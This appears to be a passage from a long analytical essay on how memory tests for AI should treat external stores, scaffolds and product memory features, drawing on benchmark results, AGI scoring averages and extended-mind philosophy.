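In *Memory Tax*, He, Zhoubian and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, on questions about long conversation histories and varied the kind of memory it could use. The questions came from three benchmarks. Those in LongMemEval are mostly about facts, those in PersonaMem-v2 require answers that suit a particular user, and those in MINT-Eval are more complex. To save money, the researchers used a fifth of PersonaMem-v2 and a tenth of MINT-Eval. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

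| What the model could use | LongMemEval | PersonaMem-v2 | MINT-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 17.6 | 28.5 | 8.5 |
| Full history in the context window | 84.0 | 43.6 | 39.7 |
| Plain RAG with two rounds of searching | 90.0 | 48.4 | 34.5 |
| Eleven dedicated memory systems | 63.0–84.0 | 38.2–45.9 | 22.9–38.4 |
| Correct evidence only | 92.8 | 69.7 | – |

The top row shows how many questions a model can get right without remembering anything. On LongMemEval, some of these correct answers come from the 6% of questions where the correct response is to decline to answer.

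In He et al.'s tests on LongMemEval, the boundary matters much more than the model. Giving GPT-5.6 Luna the full history adds 66 points, and giving it RAG adds 72. Replacing Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller model, with GPT-5.6 Luna adds only 25 points when both have the full history and 18 when both have RAG.

In PersonaMem-v2, by contrast, access to the history adds only 15 to 20 points, and the model still gets 30% of the questions wrong when it has exactly the right evidence. Part of the difficulty is working out what a preference implies for the answer, and redrawing the boundary can't fix that.

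For a strong model, the kind of store makes little difference as long as it contains the information. In *MemoryTax*, Peng (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 152 questions about one LoCoMo conversation. It answered 95% correctly with the whole conversation in its context window, 95% with Mem0 and 87% with Zep, which stores facts as a network of linked items. Three coding agents, which searched the conversation as an ordinary file, got 97% to 99%. Much of their lead came from photo captions that the other systems did not receive. On the 88 questions that did not depend on photos, accuracy was 99% or 100% with the full conversation, Mem0 and each of the agents. The study was small, with one run per combination, so differences of a point or two are not meaningful.

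A store can sharply lower a good model's score. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 87% to 45% when it read a Zep store that GPT-4o-mini had written.

### The text tasks

The table below shows the storage tasks rescored under four boundaries. "Weights alone" is the strict reading of the rules, with product memory off and a new session. "Open window" drops the new-session rule, so the material stays in the context window. "Product memory" means a chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude with its memory feature on. "Any store" allows whatever store and scaffold work best.

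"Measured" means someone has published a score, "inferred" means the score is estimated from a similar test, and "unknown" means no test is similar enough to base an estimate on. The measured zeros are GPT-5's scores. The other columns describe the strongest systems of late 2026, because most of the evidence comes from them.

| Task | Points | Weights alone | Open window | Product memory | Any store |
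|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalization | 1 | 0, measured | 0–1, inferred | 0–1, inferred | 0–1, inferred |
| Procedures | 1 | 0, measured | 0–1, inferred | 0–1, unknown | 0–1, inferred |
| Story | 1 | 0, measured | 1, inferred | 0–1, unknown | 1, inferred |
| Past events | 1 | 0, measured | 1, inferred | 0–1, unknown | 1, inferred |
| Short sequence | 1 | 0, measured | 1, inferred | 0–1, unknown | 1, inferred |
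| Word list | 1 | 0, measured | 1, inferred | 0–1, unknown | 1, inferred |
| All text tasks | 6 | 0 | 4–6 | 0–6 | 4–6 |
| Names for faces, voices and pictures | 2 | 0, measured | 0–2, unknown | 0–2, unknown | 0–2, unknown |
| Film | 1 | 0, measured | 0–1, unknown | 0–1, unknown | 0–1, unknown |
| Design | 1 | 0, measured | 0–1, unknown | 0–1, unknown | 0–1, unknown |
| All tasks | 10 | 0 | 4–10 | 0–10 | 4–10 |

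The division between text and other material is approximate. One of the five examples Hendrycks and colleagues give of the two-point task, about fictional people with names, jobs and hobbies, uses only text, while one of their two set recall examples uses a slideshow of pictures.

In each of the four tasks marked 1, the tester explicitly asks for something the system encountered in one place. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect recall from long conversations suggests that the best models could do this with an open window. The best LongMemEval results, around 95%, suggest the same for stores. These estimates assume that testers would grade the other three tasks about as strictly as the word list, which has a 90% pass mark.

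If the history fits in the window, scores in the "any store" column should never be lower than those in the "open window" column. A scaffold can save the whole transcript and reload it in the next session, which gives the model the same text it would have had in a session that stayed open.

The PersonaMem-v2 results make the personalization point less certain. But most preferences in that benchmark are implied, while the storage tasks mostly use preferences the user states outright, such as Ana's email sign-off. A system that answers fewer than half of the PersonaMem-v2 questions correctly might therefore still earn the point.

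A system that retrieves a procedure may not follow it. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026) tested BRIDGE, a deliberately minimal retrieval system, which matched published memory systems on three standard recall benchmarks with the same answering model. But when an agent had to act on its memories, BRIDGE retrieved rules and then failed to apply them. Presenting the rules more clearly closed most of the gap. Memory systems that store separate facts were best at applying stated rules, while those storing summaries of longer stretches were best at following patterns shown by example. The named cipher is a stated rule and the tester cues it by name, so a well-designed store has a good chance of passing.

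The product column is the least certain, although it describes what most people use. If a product's search of old chats works as well as plain RAG, the product should also get 4 to 6 of the text points. But the model has to start the search itself. In Peng's study, GPT-4o-mini almost never opened the conversation file when it ran inside the coding agent Claude Code, and it answered only 29% of the questions correctly. Current assistants use much better models, but an outsider can't tell how often they fail to search.

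Researchers have begun to test the memory built into products. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) covers both personal and procedural memory in the agent products Claude Code, OpenClaw and Hermes. These agents manage their own records while they work, so their results would not carry over directly to a chat assistant's memory feature.

### Faces, voices, films and designs

The other 4 points depend on perception as much as on memory. A scaffold can save a photograph or a voice recording and return it to the context window two days later. The system then only has to compare a new face or voice with the saved ones.

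GPT-5 might well have failed at that, given its zero for auditory working memory. It earned 1 of the 2 points for working memory across different kinds of material, a category that includes a task with pairs of pictures and words. Newer models may be better at all of this, but good results on text do not show that they are.

Benchmarks for agent memory offer little help. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) compares four of them and lists only LoCoMo as including more than text. Even on LoCoMo, the agents in Peng's study read captions of the photos. Captions are often enough to answer a question about what a picture shows. The best agent correctly answered seven questions that the full-context model missed, and six of those had evidence in a message with a photo. But a system could not use a caption such as "a woman with short brown hair" to pick out one face from several similar ones.

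The choice between an open window and a store affects the film task most. If three hours of video fill a million tokens, a two-hour film takes about 670,000. Two days of non-stop reading add 640,000, and the total of 1.3 million does not fit in one window. Two days of ordinary chat would fit, since they take only about 100,000 tokens, so the result could depend on what the tester counts as "48 hours". With a store, the scaffold can reload the film alone, or a summary of the plot, since the task asks only for the gist.

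Design recall could become trivial under the broadest boundary, which counts the external store as part of the system. A scaffold that saved the circuit diagram can return that file without the model drawing anything. In one of Hendrycks and colleagues' examples, testers compare the code for the system's drawing with the original's, so a copied file would match exactly. A tester who wants to measure the model's memory would have to require a new drawing.

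### What happens to the total

GPT-5's total of 57 includes no storage points, so the ranges in the table can simply be added to it.

| Boundary for the storage tasks | Storage points | GPT-5's total |
|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | 0 | 57 |
| Open window | 4–10 | 61–67 |
| Product memory | 0–10 | 57–67 |
| Any store | 4–10 | 61–67 |

These totals are hypothetical because they combine GPT-5's other scores with estimates for newer systems. GPT-5 might do worse on the storage tasks, but even with full credit for storage, its total would be no higher than 67.

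Another 4 points depend on whether the system can use search. Hendrycks and colleagues award them for avoiding hallucinations, which here means false recall, such as describing a South African campaign that Napoleon never fought. To earn them, the model must give false answers to fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, with external tools disabled. GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30% of SimpleQA, according to Khoja and Hiscott, and got none of the 4 points. With search, it could look up most of the answers and might pass, which would bring its total to at most 71.

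These two rule changes alone would raise the score by up to 14 points, nearly half the 30-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

The figure of 71 includes the other eight abilities' scores unchanged, although a scaffold might raise some of them too. GPT-5 got no credit for adaptation, a reasoning task worth one point in which a system has to discover a sorting rule and notice when it changes. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this task as related to ARC-AGI-3. According to AGI Society, changing the scaffold raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points.

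### Averages that penalize zeros

Storage can change the total much more under an average that penalizes low scores, such as the geometric mean. GPT-5's ten scores, as percentages of the available points, are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. Their geometric mean is 0 because the storage score is 0. It would be about 57 with a storage score of 50, and about 61 with a storage score of 100.

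Fourati's coherence-based measure covers a range of such averages. For *n* scores *s*ᵢ and an exponent *p*, the generalized mean is

*M*ₚ = [(1/*n*) Σᵢ max(*s*ᵢ, *ε*)^*p*]^(1/*p*),

where *ε* is a small floor that replaces any zero. With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. With *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further. For two scores of 90 and 10, these three averages are 50, 30 and 18. The coherence measure is the average of *M*ₚ over all values of *p* from −1 to 1:

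*C* = ½ ∫₋₁¹ *M*ₚ d*p*

If a system has the same score for every ability, *C* equals that score. The more uneven a system's scores are, the further *C* falls below their ordinary average.

For the first version of GPT-5's scores, Fourati's generalized mean falls from 58 at *p* = 1 to 50 at *p* = 0.5 and 16 at *p* = 0. It is almost 0 at *p* = −0.5 and *p* = −1, which is why *C* is only 24.

The published score of 16 depends on how the floor is applied. The formula puts scores on a scale from 0 to 100 and sets the floor at one-millionth, which would give a geometric mean of about 10. The mean is 16 only if the scores are fractions between 0 and 1, which makes the floor one-millionth of full marks. The results below apply the floor this way to GPT-5's corrected scores.

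| Storage score | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Coherence measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57 | 0 (15 with the floor) | 23 |
| 10 | 58 | 49 | 48 |
| 40 | 61 | 56 | 56 |
| 50 | 62 | 57 | 57 |
| 100 | 67 | 61 | 61 |
| 100, plus the 4 points for avoiding false recall | 71 | 65 | 65 |

Every storage point adds 1 to the total under the ordinary average, but under the coherence measure the first point adds 25 and the other nine together add only 13. If an assistant with its memory feature on passed only the personalization task, crediting that success would raise its coherence score from 23 to 48.

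The boundary therefore matters more under the stricter average, mainly because that average is sensitive to whether the system can pass anything at all. The uncertainty about faces, films and other non-text tasks has little effect, since the coherence measure rises only from 56 to 61 as storage goes from 4 to 10 points.

A 25-point jump for remembering how someone signs an email is hard to defend as a measure of general ability. It comes from treating a score of zero as one-millionth, which makes the step from 0 to 10 affect the overall score far more than any later step. The measure does expose a missing ability that the ordinary average hides, as Fourati intended. But publishing all ten scores, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, also does this without depending on an arbitrary floor.

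A tester could also apply a geometric mean within each ability. Fourati shows that GPT-5's reasoning score would then drop from 70 to 19, because the zero for adaptation pulls down the mean. If a tester scored the nine storage tasks this way, a system that passed every text task but failed the film task would see its score fall back to almost zero.

### Forecasts of AGI

A system with no storage points can score at most 90, which is too low to satisfy a forecast in Khoja and Hiscott's article. Khoja estimates a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model with a score above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

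A system with full marks for the other nine abilities would need more than 5 storage points to score above Khoja's threshold of 95. Passing all six text tasks would bring its total to 96, while four text points would leave it at 94. Whether the system passes the threshold therefore depends on whether its store scores at the lower or upper end of the text estimates.

Khoja seems to assume a strict boundary, since the forecast is about a "model" and depends on a breakthrough in storage. If the boundary included external stores, the text tasks would not need that breakthrough, so the probabilities should be at least as high. Suppose Khoja thought that, if everything else was ready by the end of 2028, there was a 70% chance that storage would be ready too. The chance of everything else being ready would then be 0.5/0.7, or about 71%. The article does not give a separate probability for storage,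 so the true adjustment could be larger or smaller.

GPT-5 would still score far below 95 out of 100 even if a more generous boundary gave it full credit for storage. It lost 33 points in other areas, including 7 for speed and 6 each for working memory, memory retrieval and visual processing.

If these other gaps close, two people could agree on every test result in 2028 and still disagree about whether Khoja's forecast had come true. A system with full marks elsewhere and a store that lets it pass the six text tasks would score 96 if the store counts as part of the system and 90 if it doesn't.

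## Is there a principled place to draw the boundary?

Deciding whether a system's external store should count requires a reason for including some components and leaving out others, which more tests won't provide. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that some studies of AI cognition examine the bare model, while others examine the model together with its software. The combination may have abilities that the model alone lacks. Zhou and colleagues call the line between an agent and its environment "a design choice" and decline to say what belongs to a mind. That is enough for an engineer, but a tester who publishes a memory score is making a claim about what a particular system can do, and needs a reason for saying where that system ends.

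Four cases help compare the possible reasons for drawing the boundary: a paper notebook that someone carries everywhere, the note in which Ana's assistant saved her sign-off, a LoRA adapter trained on her conversations, and a web search. The saved note is the disputed case. Hardly anyone would call a web search a memory, so a rule that counts it as one is probably wrong.

### Judging by results alone

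The simplest rule is to score how well a system remembers, whatever mechanism it uses. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues), published by Google DeepMind in March 2026, uses a version of this rule. It divides general intelligence into ten faculties, including memory, and compares AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least a high-school education. It judges memory by how much information a system can keep, for how long and how accurately. It doesn't separate short-term from long-term memory, because those terms describe mechanisms of the human brain that an AI system may not share. Under this rule, a saved note and an adapter earn the same credit if both get Ana's email signed correctly.

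Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools. They argue that companies often don't disclose how their systems work inside, and that the parts may be hard to separate. They also expect tests of the model alone to become less informative about the products people use, and they note that the human brain has modules too.

The argument about separating the parts is weaker for memory than for most components, since ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all let users switch memory off. Whether testing the model alone is informative depends on the question. In *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott argues that anyone who wants to know in research which component produces an ability has to keep the language model separate from the software attached to it. The comparison with the brain shows that a single system can have many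 parts, but it doesn't show which parts belong to the system.

Burnell and colleagues raise two problems with their own rule. The intelligence they attribute to a model would depend on the scaffold around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. And if a system looks up historical events on the internet, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory. They call these "thorny issues" and leave each test's designers to resolve them.

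The second problem is serious because the rule doesn't exclude web search. Assistants have built-in search, and a date found on the web answers a history question as well as a remembered date does. Burnell and colleagues need a criterion other than results to explain why search shouldn't count. The obvious candidate is where the information came from, since the web would supply the date whether or not the system had ever encountered it.

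The problem nearly disappears when the material is new. No website lists Ana's sign-off or the names of a tester's invented aliens, so even a system with full web access has to get them from the earlier session. Testing the whole system is therefore much safer for Hendrycks and colleagues' storage tasks than for general knowledge.

### The same tools for people

Burnell and colleagues also require that people in the comparison group get the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI system. Otherwise a system that reads from a file would be compared with people who must rely on memory.

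The rule is fair, but on easy tasks it leaves little to measure. If the task is to list 20 words after two days, people with notebooks can copy the words down and read them back. Burnell and colleagues score a system by the percentage of people it outperforms, so if 90% of the notebook group get everything right, a flawless system can outperform at most 10% of the group. The comparison is more informative when a notebook doesn't make the task trivial. A person with good notes can still forget to apply Ana's preference to a particular email, or fail to notice that moving her office day also moves her gym day.

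It is also hard to say what would count as the same tool for a person. A scaffold can search 1.68 million words almost instantly, but a person would need 112 hours, or a week at 16 hours a day, to reread them. A fair comparison would therefore have to give the person a search program and some training in using it.

An adapter has no human equivalent. If one company stores Ana's preferences in notes and another stores them in an adapter, a tester might compare the first product with people who have notebooks and the second with people who have nothing. The first would then score lower even if both products gave identical answers. To avoid this, the tester has to decide whether a built-in store is a tool, which people should also get, or part of the system, which they need not. Burnell and colleagues wanted to stay neutral about how memory works, but their equal-tools rule can make the score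 depend on it.

### Otto's notebook

Philosophers have argued about a similar boundary since the 1990s. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, describe Inga, who hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes new information in a notebook he always carries. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address in the notebook and goes.

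Clark and Chalmers claim that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened his notebook, just as Inga believed it before she thought about it. They reject the reply that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, because it adds a step that is as unnecessary for him as it would be for Inga. Nobody explains her trip by saying she believed only that the address was in her memory.

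The example rests on what Clark and Chalmers later called the parity principle. If something outside the head does a job that we would call thinking if it happened inside, it is part of the thinking. They illustrate this with Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Players take about a second to turn a shape in their imagination, but only about 0.3 seconds to turn it on the screen with a button, including the time to choose the button. They sometimes press it just to find out whether the shape fits. If an implant did the same job inside the skull, most people would call it part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no reason why the skull should make the difference.

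Clark and Chalmers don't count everything a person uses as part of the mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, can get at the information easily, and trusts it automatically. They add more tentatively that Otto consciously accepted the information earlier, which is why it is in the notebook. Clark later applied the first three conditions to other cases in *Memento's Revenge*. A book in a home library does not qualify. Google on a phone doesn't either, because people don't automatically trust what it returns.

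### Which conditions an AI store meets

The table applies the four conditions to the ways an assistant might get information from outside the current session.

| Condition | Saved note | Searchable past chats | Per-user adapter | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually consulted | Yes, if the scaffold always inserts it | Only if something starts a search | Yes, once loaded | Only if something starts a search |
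| Easy to get at | Yes | Often not | Mostly | Usually |
| Trusted automatically | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | Depends on the system |
| There because the system accepted it earlier | Often | No, the scaffold saves everything | Doubtful | No |

A note that the scaffold inserts at the start of every session meets the first two conditions better than Otto's notebook does, because the model receives the note automatically, whereas Otto has to open his notebook. Users can turn the feature off, but Clark and Chalmers allow for interruptions. Otto keeps his beliefs when he showers without his notebook, just as Inga keeps hers when she falls asleep.

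The case for counting a large searchable store as part of the system is weaker, because searches often miss the evidence needed, as Bao and colleagues found. Clark and Chalmers say they would hesitate to credit a person with a belief if she had to struggle to retrieve it and did not always succeed. By that standard, an update to the search software could turn the same saved conversations from a reference library into part of the assistant's memory. *The Library Theorem* (2026) similarly treats a model with an indexed file system as a different cognitive system from the model alone, but only while the model consults the index rather than answering from its weights.

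Speed is another possible dividing line. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) compares a store inside the agent's program, which responds in about 100 microseconds, with one across a network, which takes about 110 milliseconds. It argues that the fast store can become part of the agent's working memory, while the agent only consults the slow one. This distinction may be reasonable for working memory, which an agent needs at every step of its reasoning. It is less convincing for recalling last week's sign-off, because a tenth of a second is a small delay in writing an email. Clark and Chalmers also reject bandwidth as a test. They imagine Lucy, whose memory has a poor connection to the rest of her mind, and say that she still believes what she can recall.

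The condition about trust causes the most trouble. Clark and Chalmers expected the internet to fail the conditions for most people, except someone unusually reliant on computers, good at using them and trusting. That describes many AI agents rather well. An agent that searched constantly and accepted whatever it found could satisfy the first three conditions, and the whole web would become part of its memory. If its developer then taught it to doubt what it read, its memory would shrink, so the criterion wrongly favors gullible agents.

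### Rupert's telephone directory

The philosopher Robert Rupert found this weakness in the human case in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004). He observes that directory assistance is always available to Otto, easy to use and trustworthy about phone numbers, so the first three conditions lead to the absurd conclusion that Otto already knows every listed number.

The fourth condition avoids this, since Otto never accepted those numbers. But it also means that what belongs to Otto's memory depends on events inside his head. Rupert argues that it is then simpler to say that Otto's mind is in the usual place and he uses the notebook as a tool.

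The fourth condition is even harder to apply to AI, because nobody knows whether a language model consciously accepts anything. The products also save information without anyone deciding to. ChatGPT's background process, for example, writes memories that neither the user nor the answering model asked for. Feng and Liu note in *Redefining External Memory in the AI Era* that accounts of external memory have traditionally required someone to record the information on purpose, and they think personalized AI tools have changed this.

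Consciousness may not be needed to exclude the directory, because the directory already fails the test of whether a record would be different if the session had gone differently. The philosopher William Lycan suggests a related test, that the person must have caused the record to exist. Rupert objects that someone can create an enormous database with one keystroke without understanding anything in it.

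He is right about that, and the objection applies to agents too. An agent that downloaded a telephone directory during a session without reading it would have changed its store but learned none of the numbers. The test must therefore also require that the system took in the information during the session. For a language model, this means that the information passed through the context window. This requirement excludes the unread directory but not Ana's sign-off, which passed through the window even when the scaffold saved the whole transcript without choosing anything.

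### Connected to a mind, or part of one?

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Their point is that a close connection to something doesn't make an object part of it. Nerves make muscles contract, but they aren't part of the muscles. Adams and Aizawa think Otto's notebook could be part of his mind only if its own processes were of the right kind, however often he consults it and however much he trusts it.

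Clark replies that neither a notebook nor a single neuron is cognitive by itself, and that the claim is about Otto and the notebook together. Nobody therefore has to say that the pencil thinks, but the reply leaves open how far the larger system extends.

Adams and Aizawa want a theory of what makes a process cognitive, and concede that psychology has no established one. They propose that cognitive processes involve content that doesn't depend on convention. A stop sign means "stop" because people agreed that it would, but a thought can be about a tree without any such agreement. On this proposal, Ana's saved note looks like the stop sign, because its English words get their meaning from convention. The numbers in her adapter look more like a brain state, since no convention assigns them a meaning.

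That doesn't justify counting adapters and excluding notes if Adams and Aizawa are also right that cognitive processes, as a matter of fact, occur only in brains. The adapter would then fail too, along with the weights and everything else that earned GPT-5 points. Part of their evidence is outdated, though. They compared the brain with personal computers, DVD players and other electronics, and noted that only the brain could process language or recognize faces in varied conditions, but machines can now do both.

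Their objection is still useful against the common practice of reporting an assistant's memory as the language model's. If an assistant remembers Ana's sign-off because of its store, it doesn't follow that the model inside it remembers anything. Crediting the model would repeat the mistake about the pencil. The objection doesn't apply to crediting the assistant, which includes the store by definition.

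### Does memory have to resemble human memory?

Rupert also argues from experiments. Psychologists ask people to learn pairs of names, such as John and his wife Sally, and then tell them that everyone has remarried, so John is now married to Mary. People learn the second list more slowly because the first interferes. Someone who wrote both lists in a notebook wouldn't have this difficulty. People also remember a pair of words such as "cow" and "ball" better if they make up their own sentence connecting them than if they read someone else's. With a notebook, it makes no difference who wrote the sentence. Rupert concludes that human memory and notebooks are different kinds of thing, and that a category broad enough to cover both would explain very little.

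Applied to AI, this argument separates weights from notes. O'Neill and colleagues' model often gave the newest fact when asked about an older one, which resembles interference. It also learned far more from varied restatements than from repetition, much as people learn better when they elaborate on the material. These resemblances to human memory are loose, and the experiments were not designed to show them. A saved note, however, has neither property. This difference could be a reason for Hendrycks and colleagues to accept an adapter and reject a database, though their paper doesn't give it.

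Showing human-like interference is a poor reason to count an adapter as memory in a test that scores accuracy, because interference makes people and models forget. If engineers built an adapter that learned everything at once and never confused two facts, it would resemble human memory less than today's adapters do, so by this argument it would have a weaker claim to be memory.

Wheeler (2010), in *In Defense of Extended Functionalism*, makes the same complaint about the human case. He argues that the details of human memory should not set the standard. Instead, we should first decide what makes something part of a cognitive system, without mentioning its location, and then judge both brains and notebooks by that description. He compares this to equality before the law, where citizens are judged by the law rather than by comparison with each other. He also answers Adams and Aizawa's claim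 that a distinctive ability should depend on a distinctive mechanism by pointing out that humans and fruit flies both break down alcohol, but use enzymes with unrelated structures and different chemical reactions.

*Hallucinating with AI* (2025) describes a "second wave" of extended mind theorists who don't require a tool to match the brain. They think a tool can extend a mind by doing something the brain cannot. A database that never confuses John's two wives would qualify because of this difference from human memory.

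These replies seem enough to answer Rupert's experiments, but Wheeler's reply depends on a description of cognition that nobody has agreed on. Clark offers a more practical standard, that stored information should guide reasoning and behavior as a remembered fact does. He developed it in reply to the philosopher Terry Dartnall, who objected that a chip containing a physics textbook wouldn't give its owner knowledge of physics. Clark accepts that notebook entries, unlike human memories, don't change while they are stored, but he thinks it is enough that an entry guides Otto's reasoning and behavior in this way when Otto retrieves it. ChatGPT's stored memories do change, because a background process revises them.

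Testers can check this for AI, and current stores only partly pass. On MEME, DeepSeek-V4-Flash rarely worked out the consequences of a change when it relied on a store, but usually did when given the right evidence. If Ana's assistant can repeat that her office day is now Thursday but can't work out when she goes to the gym, the stored fact functions only partly as a memory.

### Why memory tests forbid notes

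A psychologist who reads out a word list and asks people to recall it two days later doesn't allow notes. The usual reason, according to Burnell and colleagues, is that restricting tools controls the conditions and isolates one mental process. With notes, the scores would partly depend on how neatly people write and whether they remembered to bring their notebooks.

Banning notes works in a human memory test because a person without notes still has a memory to test. A language model with fixed weights cannot carry a phone number into a new session without an external store. Banning the store is correct when testing whether the weights learned, though the result is known in advance. It is wrong for testing whether the assistant retains what users tell it, because the store is the component that retains it.

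Otto seems to be a counterexample. A neurologist would take his notebook away, find that he couldn't recall the museum's address, and rightly conclude that his memory was impaired, even though he can get to the museum with it. Clark discusses a similar character, Leonard in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on photographs, notes and tattoos. Khoja and Hiscott could say that an assistant with an external store is like Leonard, since they describe AI models as having a form of amnesia.

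The comparison describes the model well, but it assumes that the assistant is impaired. The neurologist calls Otto impaired because healthy people can do the task without a notebook. No assistant can do it without a store, so an ordinary assistant doesn't fall short of any comparable standard. And a sensible examiner would let Otto use the notebook when assessing whether he can safely live alone.

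However, being a normal part of an assistant isn't enough to make something part of the assessed system. Web search is now a normal part of many assistants, but when the answer is on the web, search can supply it without the system having retained anything. The psychologist bans outside help for this reason. The same reason doesn't exclude a store that begins empty, because it can't supply an answer unless the system has retained something.

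A delayed-recall test also assumes that the same individual is present on both occasions. This is obvious for a person, but less so for a language model that talks to millions of people. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that users are best understood as talking to a virtual entity tied to a conversation's memory, rather than to the abstract model. If he is right, a tester who opens a new session with nothing carried over may be questioning a different entity, which would fail as a stranger would because it never saw the word list. A defender of the strict rule can reply that "GPT-5" names a model, and that the test was always about the model.

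### Fast and slow learning in the brain

According to an influential theory in neuroscience, human memory relies on two brain systems. This counts against the idea that a person's real memory is a single thing in a single place, which gives the strict rule some of its appeal. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) starts from the fact that damage to the hippocampus and the areas around it disrupts recent memories but leaves old ones intact. It proposes that the brain first stores a new experience by changing connections in the hippocampal system, which later reactivates the memory in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. Each reactivation changes the connections in the neocortex a little, and old memories survive the damage because they depend on these accumulated changes.

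The theory also explains why one system would not be enough. A network that learns by adjusting shared connections can discover general patterns if it learns slowly, with each item mixed in among others. Learning a new item all at once would disrupt what it had already learned. According to McClelland and colleagues, the hippocampal system can learn quickly without this disruption, and then gradually feeds the new material to the neocortex.

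If an examiner could count only what the neocortex had stored, healthy people would probably do badly on most of Hendrycks and colleagues' tasks, because a memory as recent as a word list from two days ago still relies on the hippocampus. A rule that credits only slow changes to a model's main weights therefore requires something that human memory doesn't do either. GPT-5's published scores look much like those of a patient with hippocampal damage, with some credit for retrieving old knowledge and none for storing anything new.

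The theory also weakens the claim that a separate store is just a workaround. In language models too, learning quickly conflicts with retaining what was learned earlier, so a designer would have good reason to add a separate store that can be updated quickly, even with an unlimited budget.

The theory gives less support for counting text files. Both of the brain's systems store information by changing connections between neurons, so the closest match to the hippocampus may be a per-user adapter or Lin and colleagues' memory table. The hippocampal system also trains the neocortex, whereas a saved note may never change the model's weights. An assistant that kept conversations as text and used them to retrain its model each month, mixed with older material, would be closer to how the brain's two systems work together. The theory supports counting more than one store, but a tester can't use it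 to decide which formats are acceptable.

### The hardest case for each rule

The table shows how each rule treats the four cases. For the notebook, the question is whether it counts as part of the memory of the person who carries it. Only the last rule survived Rupert's objection about the keystroke.

| Rule | Notebook | Saved note | Per-user adapter | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the tester bans it |
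| Extended mind, first three conditions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for a trusting agent |
| Resemblance to human memory | No | No | Partly | No |
| Rules of human memory tests | No | No, if a note is a note | Yes | No |
| Information the system took in earlier | Yes, for what the person wrote | Yes | Yes | No |

Judging by results makes sense in that Ana has no reason to care about file formats, but it works worst for web search, because it cannot distinguish an answer the assistant remembered from one it found published. The extended-mind conditions also take into account how the assistant uses a store, so one it seldom consults or searches badly has a weaker claim to count as its memory than one it always uses. These conditions also work worst for web search, since the internet could count as the memory of an agent that readily believes what it finds there.

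The rules for testing human memory rightly exclude help that could supply the answer by itself. They work least well for a saved note, which looks like outside help by human standards but may be the only part of the assistant that retains anything. Requiring a resemblance to human memory makes it possible to distinguish an adapter from a note, but the hardest case for this criterion is an adapter that works perfectly.

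Asking whether the system took in the information earlier gives the most sensible answers and requires no theory of consciousness. The hardest case for this approach is a notebook that somebody else has edited. The philosopher Kim Sterelny, whose objection Clark discusses, points out that notebooks sit in a shared world where other people can tamper with them, so their owners have reason to check what they read. AI stores have the same weakness, since Ana or anyone who gets into her account can rewrite her assistant's notes. If she corrects a wrong entry by hand the day before a test, the assistant will get the right answer from the store without having remembered it.

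The rule also doesn't determine whether to score the model or the assistant. Ana's sign-off was in the model's context window for a time, but afterward it remained only in the store. A tester can truthfully report that the assistant remembered it and the model didn't, so the model and the assistant need separate scores.

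## Can removing a store show what the model itself remembers?

A tester can get separate scores for a model and an assistant by ablation, which means removing one component and testing again. *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?* (2026) defines the contribution of component *i* as

Δᵢ = Φ(*H*) − Φ(*H*₋ᵢ),

where Φ(*H*) is the score with the complete scaffold and Φ(*H*₋ᵢ) is the score without that component, or with a neutral substitute for it. If Ana's assistant scored 8 out of 10 on the storage tasks with its saved notes and 0 without them, the notes would contribute 8 points. The tester can publish both scores without first deciding whether the notes belong to the assessed system.

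### Extending an ability or replacing a missing one

Reynolds uses removal to separate two kinds of scaffold. He calls a scaffold compensation if it extends an ability the system already has and, like Hendrycks and colleagues, contortion if it replaces an ability the system lacks. He illustrates the difference with two hypothetical systems that both score 80% on retrieval.

| System | Full support | Reduced support | No support |
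|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps facts in a long context window | 80% | 45% | 20% |
| Uses RAG | 80% | 70% | 65% |

For the RAG system, reduced support means that 30% of the database entries are corrupted. The context-window system loses three quarters of its score without its context, so Reynolds concludes that the original 80% measured the scaffold. The RAG system loses less than a fifth of its score, so he credits it with a real ability that the database improves.

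As a rule of thumb, he says a scaffold extends an ability if each step down lowers the score by less than 20 points, and replaces it if the first step lowers the score by more than 30 points or the second causes near-total collapse. He also predicts that switching off RAG will reduce it by less than 10 points in the good case and more than 30 in the bad one. His own RAG system loses 15 points, which fits neither prediction, but he calls all these thresholds provisional.

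The distinction makes sense for old knowledge, because a model that loses its database can still recall facts from its weights. It is much less useful for new information, which a model with fixed weights can't recall once the store is removed. Any store that holds a user's phone number will therefore look like a replacement, however well it works. Reynolds also supposes that his RAG system retains 74% of what it is taught when tested without tools. No model with fixed weights could do that, so his hypothetical system must have a second memory that public assistants lack.

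### The profile-stability index

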